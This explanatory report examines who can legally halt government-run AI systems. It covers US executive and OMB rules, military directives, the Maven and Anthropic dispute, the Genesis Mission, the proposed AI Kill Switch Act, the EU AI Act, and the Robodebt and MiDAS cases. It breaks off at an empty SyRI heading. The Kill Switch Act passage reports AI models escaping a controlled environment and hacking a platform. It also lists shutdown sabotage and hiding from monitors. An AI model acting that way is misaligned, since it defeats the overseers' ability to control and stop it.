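# Who can halt a government-run AI system, and how that authority is protected

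## Government as both operator and overseer of AI

Governments both regulate and run artificial intelligence. Public agencies use it to help decide who gets benefits, armed forces use it to choose targets, and national laboratories train scientific models on publicly funded supercomputers. People usually picture AI regulation as the state checking a system that a company built. In that arrangement, the regulator can order the company to stop, and the company cannot dismiss the regulator.

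When a government runs an AI system itself, no outside regulator can order it to halt the system. The order has to come from the executive branch, a court or the legislature, and each has trouble giving it. An official in the executive branch usually reports, ultimately, to the same minister or president who wants the system running. A court has to wait for someone with a right to sue to bring a case, and few people can sue over a system they don't know exists. A legislature can ban or defund nearly anything, but rarely within the hours or days that an emergency may allow.

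### The basic terms

The operator is the government body, with its contractors, that runs an AI system or a hazardous facility. An overseer is a person or body that checks whether the operator is working safely and is not responsible for what the operator produces. A project manager whose career depends on finishing a model is not an overseer of that model, even if the manager cares a great deal about safety.

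A halt is an order that stops a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data), a deployment or one particular use of a system, temporarily or permanently. Stop authority is the legal power to order a halt that the operator must obey. It is different from the practical ability to stop a machine, which a data center technician can have without any right to use it and a judge with stop authority may lack.

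Restart authority is the power to decide that a halted system may run again. It gets less attention than the authority to stop one but may matter more, because an operator that can restart a system can quickly undo an overseer's halt.

Oversight is advisory when the operator must respond to the overseer's findings but may reject them. The Energy Department, which is its own nuclear regulator at its weapons sites, receives outside safety advice on these terms. Oversight is binding when the operator must carry out the overseer's decisions. Even binding powers are of little use if the overseer can be fired immediately for using them, so the law sometimes adds insulation, meaning rules on appointment, removal, funding, access and quorum (the smallest number of members a board needs to act) that protect the overseer from the operator and its superiors.

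Ownership determines whose cooperation is needed to carry out a legal order to halt an AI system, though it gives nobody the legal right to order a public body to halt. An AI system has three parts, which may have different owners. The hardware is the chips and the building that houses them, and whoever runs the building can cut the power. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software around it, and whoever controls the running copy can withdraw or alter it. The data are the records or sensor feeds, and an owner who cuts them off leaves the system with nothing to process. The cooperation needed differs among tools for benefits, policing and visas; military and intelligence systems; computing at national laboratories; and a centralized state project to build the most capable models, which so far exists only in proposals.

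### Tools for benefits, policing and visas

A benefits office, police force or visa authority that adopts an AI tool often buys it from a vendor. The agency holds the case files, but the vendor usually owns the model and may also host it, on its own machines or rented ones. If the agency still has enough caseworkers, it can stop using the tool by telling them to ignore its output and decide cases by hand. Whether it can make narrower changes, such as barring the tool from one class of claims or going back to last month's version, depends on what it bought.

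Arthur D. Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, argued in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that the contract determines whether an American agency gets usable logs, notice of changes to the model, test results and a right to intervene. An agency with weak terms may be "buying functionality while surrendering control".

In Sidney's typical case, a tool passes legal review and procurement and goes into use in a benefits workflow. Months later, somebody suspects that the office is using it outside the assumptions that justified its approval. He wants someone in the agency to be able to halt or narrow the use at that point, without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. He also wants records of who approved the system, with what limits, and who chose to keep relying on it. His opinion column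 explains how agencies come to lack such a person but gives no count of those that do.

### Military and intelligence systems

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave the number of users as about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign. Both officials were promoting the system, and their figures measure how much the military uses it, not how often it errs. The figures do suggest how much a halt would now interrupt. In March,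 the deputy defense secretary also ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, meaning a permanent acquisition program, by the end of the fiscal year.

The Pentagon licenses the Maven software rather than owning it. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes an expansion of that license starting October 1. The government owns the intelligence data, and the Pentagon wants to change who owns the hardware. Mazol told a conference that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers, and he asked Congress to fund a program called AI Arsenal. Under that program, the government would own the data centers, but contractors would operate them and have physical access to the machines.

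In 2026, a dispute over how much control a vendor keeps after delivery went to court. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, opposed the use of its technology for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company disapproved of the use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

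According to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote in a court filing that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch", cannot see what military users type, and can supply an update only if both the government and its cloud provider approve. Ramasamy has an interest in the lawsuit, but the Defense Department told the court that it was working with cloud companies to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not change the installed systems on their own. That would remove any such ability his account left out. Either way, the government and the firm that hosts the model end up with the practical ability to stop it once it is installed.

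Courts have issued conflicting rulings on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a district judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation in a separate suit by two votes to one. The majority thought that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge did not think that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was a supply chain risk under the law. Lin's ruling against the government remained in effect.

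Built-in restrictions are weaker than a halt. A model that refuses a type of request blocks that use only until the operator replaces the model. After the Pentagon canceled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, OpenAI made a deal to supply the military, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the President and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). He was responding to a vendor, and his statement leaves open who within the department, if anyone, can stop a system that its leaders want to use.

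### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories do research in fields from physics to nuclear weapons, and they now also house a large government AI program, the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025 (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The order directs the Energy Secretary to "establish and operate" a shared platform of supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific datasets and AI models. The program will use federal data to train foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that users adapt to particular tasks. Other models are to work as agents that test hypotheses and automate research steps.

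The order also covers robotic laboratories and production facilities where AI directs experiments or manufacturing. Halting one could mean stopping physical equipment mid-process, which is harder to do safely than ending a computation.

The program has grown quickly. Its first-year cohort had reached 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that the program's first supercomputer, Lux, was live at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee by November. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers at number 14 and is one of two machines that the chip company AMD is developing in a $1 billion deal with the department.

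Oak Ridge leases the Lux supercomputer. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at the laboratory, said in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) that the laboratory operates the machine and provides the data, space, power and cooling. So the people who could physically switch Lux off are laboratory staff, who work for the contractor that runs Oak Ridge for the department.

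Private companies may be able to halt other parts of the program. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis consortium. Compute credits normally buy time on someone else's machines, and a company hosting a Genesis workload could cut it off, which AMD probably could not do with Lux. The national laboratories also run commercial models alongside those they train themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described his company in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* as the first frontier developer to deploy models there.

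The chain of command is much clearer than the ownership. According to the Department of Energy, laboratory teams handle the data, infrastructure and models. Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, directs the mission. The Energy Secretary and the President are above him, and the President's science adviser provides general leadership. Everyone in that chain is responsible for delivering the program, so none of them is an overseer in the sense used here.

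The order requires security measures, including user vetting and protection against cyberattack, but it has no provision for halting the platform or for independent safety review. The Secretary must report to the President every year on the platform's operational status, its integration across laboratories, its users, research results, partnerships and any further authority the program needs. The required topics do not include safety incidents. The order leaves existing legal powers in place, so any safety rules that already bind the laboratories still apply. It also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so an outsider could not sue merely because the department had failed to follow it.

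### A centralized state project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes the safeguards such a project would need, without taking a side on whether it should exist. The government might not have to buy the AI companies to gain command of their chips and developers. She suggests it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President control the supply of scarce materials and compel firms to accept defense contracts, though she concedes that the Act's reach is disputed. The data centers she proposes would have no connection to outside networks, so nobody could shut them down remotely. Even an order from the President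 to stop would have to go through a designated person inside the project.

Her design also divides four powers among different groups. An internal audit team investigates how the project manages its risks. A separate risk-monitoring team advises by estimating the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Technical staff, however junior, can stop a training run at once. If nobody lower down resolves the concern, a board of technical experts decides whether the run may resume. Staff must first give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The groups' powers overlap in one respect, since any member of staff who fears an extreme and imminent risk could trigger the first halt. An engineer who stopped a run could not keep it stopped alone, because a longer pause needs increasingly senior approval and the board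 makes the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its power by law. This would help protect the board, since one that exists only by a president's order can be abolished by a later order.

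## Who can order a government AI system stopped today

Congress has not created an expert board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that only Congress could set up and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. Without such a body, the authority to stop a government system comes from ordinary management powers, a budget office memorandum, military rules and, to a small extent, the supplier's contract.

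### The President and agency heads

The Constitution gives executive power to the President, and statutes give department heads authority over their own staff and systems. Either can order an agency to stop using an AI system without first proving that it is dangerous, and the order takes effect as fast as staff can carry it out. The President can reverse an agency head's order and can usually dismiss the agency head. Only the courts and Congress can overrule the President. The President and department heads can also restart the system, so a halt lasts only as long as they want it to.

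On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year and must personally report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. A department could therefore lose a system it wants to keep because of how the supplier behaved. The memorandum contains no comparable order to drop a system that turns out to be unsafe.

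NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, along with the guidance attached to it.

### Chief AI officers and the duty to discontinue

Civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum by Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told every agency to name a chief AI officer and set rules for the riskier uses of AI. M-25-21 still appears to be the governing document. OMB's later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), deals with buying language models, and Trump cited M-25-21 in NSPM-11 as the civilian model for national security rules.

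The strictest rules in M-25-21 cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Vought listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding who qualifies for benefits, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants and screening job candidates. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these uses. They had to test each system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train staff, provide human oversight and offer affected people a human review. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices.

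That is probably the closest thing in American policy to a general duty to halt government AI. But the duty falls on "the agency" and names no official who must act, and Vought set no deadline for acting once somebody finds a failure. The duty applies when safeguards are missing. If a system has all the safeguards and still performs badly, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it, and must stop using it if proper risk mitigation is impossible. The agency itself judges whether mitigation is possible.

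M-25-21 does not expressly authorize the chief AI officer to switch a system off, but the officer can at any time make the duty to discontinue apply by ruling that a use is high-impact after all or by revoking a waiver. The officer can also deny a pilot program an exemption from the minimum practices by refusing to certify it.

The chief AI officer also grants the waivers. To waive a minimum practice, the officer must find in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Vought forbade officers to delegate this decision. They must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. The second ground is more worrying for safety, because an agency that depends heavily on a system can argue that almost any interruption would obstruct critical operations.

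The chief AI officer is not an overseer in the sense used here, because the job includes promoting AI. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) calls the officers "change agents and AI advocates". The agency head picks the officer and may choose the chief information officer, who may already run the agency's computer systems. In larger agencies, the officer is vice-chair of an AI governance board under the deputy secretary.

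Vought required an independent review of each high-impact use. The reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped develop the system, and the reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk. Vought encouraged agencies to give that decision to someone accountable for the program's results. The review is advisory, since the official can accept the risk despite the reviewer's objections.

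Outside enforcement is weak. OMB can ask for documents and conduct accountability reviews, but M-25-21 gives it no express power to order a particular system shut off. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system would have to sue under another law.

Much of the most powerful government AI falls outside the duty. Vought excluded AI used as part of national security systems and exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. He also excluded AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to build an application for an agency. The memorandum's definition of an agency leaves out government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories that do national defense research. These exclusions probably leave most of the Genesis Mission uncovered, although the Energy Department would still have to follow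 the rules for a tool it used in its own decisions, such as hiring.

### How Homeland Security handled the deadline

The deadline to comply or discontinue was April 3, 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has more than 50 high-impact AI uses and posted its updated inventory in July. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had happened between April and July to uses whose safeguards the department had not documented.

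Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, did retire two high-impact tools. One screened résumés. The other, Hurricane Score, had since 2019 rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. If she is right, ICE may have dropped it for reasons unrelated to M-25-21.

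Agencies relabeled other systems, which could satisfy the duty on paper without turning anything off. ICE moved a license plate tool back to "pilot" status, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE gave no reason and deleted the entries on safeguards, all of which had previously read "in-progress". A pilot is exempt only if it is limited in scale and duration, which a tool already in operation may not be. Customs and Border Protection reclassified a mobile identity tool for travelers as not high-impact and also removed the safeguard entries without explanation.

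The definition of "high-impact" makes this kind of relabeling possible. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. Pre-employment screening is on Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses, but the presumption applies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can argue that a human recruiter made the decision.

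DHS then gave its chief AI officer a broader waiver power. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that a directive in effect since September lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can grant a waiver with no end date, without an independent check by the department's privacy or civil rights staff, and without telling Congress or the public.

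The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so an officer who waived one of M-25-21's minimum practices should still have to report the waiver to OMB and recertify it every year. But the surveillance ban is DHS's own rule, and M-25-21's conditions do not obviously apply to a waiver of it.

### An agency that names someone

At least one agency has decided who can stop an AI system once it is in use, although Sidney complained in Nextgov that agencies have not. In September 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the Energy Department on safety at its nuclear weapons sites, published its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Lee, 2025). The plan lets the board's chief AI officer suspend or revoke the use of any AI application, whether or not it is high-impact.

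Lee, who wrote the plan, is that officer. He would act on advice from a working group that draws members from across the agency and reports to the executive director. The plan shows that an agency can establish who may suspend an AI application in a single sentence, but it sets no time limit for a suspension and does not name anyone who decides whether a suspended application may resume. The power was untested, because the board, which had 110 employees, was still looking for a platform on which to run its first AI tools.

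### Military rules and Directive 3000.09

For weapons, the main rules are in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023 and added a senior-level oversight group. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, said the directive does not ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

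The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from its operator. The directive also repeats the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "governable", meaning that people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

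These are mostly design and training requirements, meant to ensure that a weapon has a working off switch and an operator who knows how to use it. The operator may be able to stop the weapon within seconds, but a senior commander who disagrees can order it back into action. The requirements don't give anyone outside the chain of command the right to order a shutdown.

Outside review comes earlier, when senior Pentagon officials decide whether the military may develop and later field certain autonomous weapons. The deputy defense secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. A legislative provision summarized by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive within 30 days, including its rationale and expected duration. Congress would still have to pass a law to undo the waiver.

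Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and to review it annually after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rapid revision, asking how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The 2023 requirements described above may have changed since then or be about to change.

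The directive covers weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to Maven, which helps people choose targets but does not fire anything. NSPM-11 called for a separate policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, that would stay close to civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". If that policy includes the civilian rules' duty to discontinue, the duty might apply to systems like Maven for the first time since Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never learn whether it names anyone who can order a halt.

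### The supplier's power to withhold a model

A supplier's power to stop a government from using its system comes from its contract and its control of the running copy. Before delivery, it can refuse to sell, or sell only with limits on use. The Brennan Center reports that Anthropic refused to drop such limits from its contract, and that the Pentagon responded with the supply chain designation. The courts have not finally ruled on the designation, but the Pentagon has already turned to another supplier. A refusal to sell stops a government project only if no competitor offers a comparable model.

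After delivery, a supplier's power to stop a model depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model on its own machines can cut off an agency at once, though it may face a claim for breach of contract. Anthropic told the court that it cannot cut off access to the copies of Claude on the military's systems.

In NSPM-11, Trump made it general policy to remove this power. National security agencies must ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. The memorandum also rules out material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has a serious reason for this policy, since a supplier that shut down a system mid-operation could get soldiers killed. But the policy also removes one of the few ways someone outside the chain of command could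 stop a military system. To keep such an outside check without the risk of a vendor shutdown, the Pentagon could give an emergency stop to a separate government body, but NSPM-11 does not provide for one.

### Orders to private developers

The government has acted much faster against a private company than any of these rules would require it to act against itself. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center reports that the bureau relied on its power over exports of sensitive technology. Another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities.

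The order covered foreign nationals, but it affected other users too. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The bureau acted before the government could have set up the classified testing process that Trump had ordered earlier that month, so the halt did not depend on a completed government test.

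Export controls would be a poor tool for halting a government system. They restrict who may receive a technology, and an American agency is not exporting a model when its own staff use it in the United States. The Commerce Secretary also reports to the same President as the agency running the system.

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a stop authority designed for AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that some of its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

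Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsor's text of July 13, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include:

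- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- a model hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident had already occurred, not on a credible warning alone. Companies might still have to build graduated controls, such as a way to slow a model down, for use when there is a credible risk of an incident.

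A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ignoring an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators. The bill has no separate procedure for deciding when a model may run again, so the Secretary would presumably decide, except on appeal.

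The bill would almost certainly not cover a system that the government runs for itself. It would cover only entities that make their technology available to third parties and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The technology must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A national laboratory could meet the computing threshold but not the revenue one. By rule, the Secretary could change these definitions each year but could not remove the bill's exemption for anyone who operates a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

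An order to a commercial supplier could still interrupt government work, because shutting down a developer-hosted model for everyone would also shut it down for any agency using it. For models installed on military networks, the bill would be hard to reconcile with NSPM-11. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, while NSPM-11 is meant to prevent companies from having that ability over military systems. If enacted, the bill would override the memorandum where the two conflicted, but it does not mention military copies, so a court might have to decide whether Congress meant to cover them.

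The House has not voted on the bill, according to a PolicyRisk listing that shows members of both parties joining as cosponsors up to October 5. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if a later version covered government systems, the order would come from a cabinet secretary whose own department runs many of them. CISA has also lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center.

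### The European Union's AI Act

European law covers government use of AI more extensively. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to public authorities that use AI as well as to companies. It treats many uses in benefits, policing, migration and the courts as high-risk. A public body that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or basic rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

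National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, can also act against the operator's wishes. If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the regulator can order the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not comply, the regulator can restrict or prohibit the system. For many police, border and court systems, the regulator must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same standards of independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the regulator for the EU's own institutions. The regulator's decisions are binding, though each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

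The Act's rule on live facial recognition is even stricter. Police may use it in public places only for a few listed purposes, and they need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data.

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them, and systems built solely for scientific research. A European counterpart to Maven would be exempt, and much of a European Genesis Mission probably would be too.

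The EU AI Act's bans, including its limits on live facial recognition, have applied since February 2, 2025. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those duties, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing. The regulator's powers over a given system therefore depend on whether that delay took effect. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2, 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

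The table lists each holder's powers, including those that exist only in the American bill.

| Holder | Legal source | What the holder can stop | How fast | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Constitution and statutes | Any system the executive branch runs | As fast as staff can act | Courts, Congress |
| Agency head | Statutes governing the agency | Any system the agency runs | As fast as staff can act | President, courts, Congress |
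| Chief AI officer | M-25-21 and agency policy | High-impact uses without required safeguards, indirectly; any AI application at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | No set time | Agency head |
| Military commander or operator | Chain of command; Directive 3000.09 requires usable controls | A weapon under that person's control | Possibly seconds | Senior commanders, Defense Secretary, President |
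| Supplier | Contract and control of the running copy | A service it hosts, or future sales; little on military networks | At once if it hosts the model | A court, on a contract claim; the agency can also switch suppliers |
| Commerce Department | Export control law | Foreign access to a private developer's model | When the company receives the order | President, courts |
| Homeland Security Secretary (proposed) | AI Kill Switch Act | A large commercial model, after a covered incident | As soon as practicable | President, federal appeals court |
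| EU national regulator | AI Act | High-risk systems, including those of public bodies, outside defense and national security | Up to 15 working days for the operator to comply | National courts; European Commission in some disputes between countries |
| EU court or independent authority | AI Act | Police use of live facial recognition in public places | Immediately on refusing approval | A higher court, under national law |

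## Government automated systems that were stopped, and by whom

Governments have little experience of halting their own modern AI systems, but several have had to stop simpler automated ones. The best-documented cases are Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS, the Dutch system SyRI and a British tool for sorting visa applications. In each case the operator could have switched the software off itself, but stopping it usually took years and often required outside pressure.

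### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a program that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. Much of the public record comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, averaged it over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they could not.

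This calculation is wrong for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would average A$1,000 a fortnight. If that person claimed benefits in the second half and truthfully reported no earnings, the software would still calculate A$1,000 of apparently undeclared income for each of those fortnights.

Lawyers gave the first warning before the program existed. The Department of Social Services, which worked on the proposal with the separate Department of Human Services, asked for legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging did not accord with the law, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. A Cabinet committee approved the program on March 25, 2015, from a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark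 Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the proposal was being prepared.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the first pilot to April 2015. By the end of 2016 the public was complaining that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful, and in January 2017 Human Services, which ran the program, paused it. The department could therefore halt the program quickly when it wanted to, but it also had the authority to restart it, and it was fixing problems with how people experienced the rollout rather than the income averaging itself.

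The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry into Robodebt on his own initiative. The royal commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, met the Ombudsman's staff on January 16, 2017 and did not tell them about the 2014 legal advice. Officials later handed over the advice with the false explanation that the program had changed enough to remove the problem. They also supplied a newer, incorrect legal opinion that a lawyer had written under pressure. In April the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was operating consistently with the law, and the program resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

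An overseer reviewed the right program at the right time but cleared it because the operator's allies controlled what the overseer saw. This was arguably worse than no review, since officials could then cite the review as an independent finding in the program's favor.

More warnings followed. Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, testified that he had raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). In 2018 the head of the department asked its chief lawyer whether the program was lawful. People who challenged their debts also won many cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the program continued despite those rulings. Each ruling settled only one person's debt,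 so the department could keep averaging everyone else's income.

In September 2019 Australia's Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the income averaging used in the Robodebt program broke social security law. In November, five years after the first legal advice, the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt. It later promised to cancel the affected debts and repay the money it had collected. The Federal Court also ruled the program unlawful in 2019, so it is hard to say how much the advice and the litigation each contributed to stopping it.

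The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the royal commission. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer either Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was too weak and their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

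### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake two years earlier. From October 2013 its MiDAS system automatically decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The agency often spread a claimant's wages evenly over a quarter, which could make it look as if the person had worked in weeks for which they claimed benefits. This practice accounted for 72% of the fraud findings that the agency later reversed in one large review, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor has since disallowed the practice.

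The published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different groups of cases. The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had rechecked some of them and found the system wrong 93% of the time. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That figure might exaggerate the problem, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In a later review, the agency had gone through 14,454 of 28,000 cases by May 2017 and overturned 47.5% of them. The 93% rate applies only to the cases the state rechecked, not to all 53,633, but even the lowest of these rates is very high for accusations of fraud.

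The Michigan agency that ran MiDAS had the power to stop it from deciding cases, and did so in August 2015, after 22 months. Since then only trained staff have made fraud findings. It is less clear who first reported the problem. The auditor's reports came after the halt, so they cannot have caused it. One of them, in April 2016, found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people adequate notice, which kept them from appealing in time. Appeals are one of the few ways an agency learns that its software is flagging innocent people for fraud, so this failure made such errors harder to detect while MiDAS was running.

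### SyRI in the Netherlands

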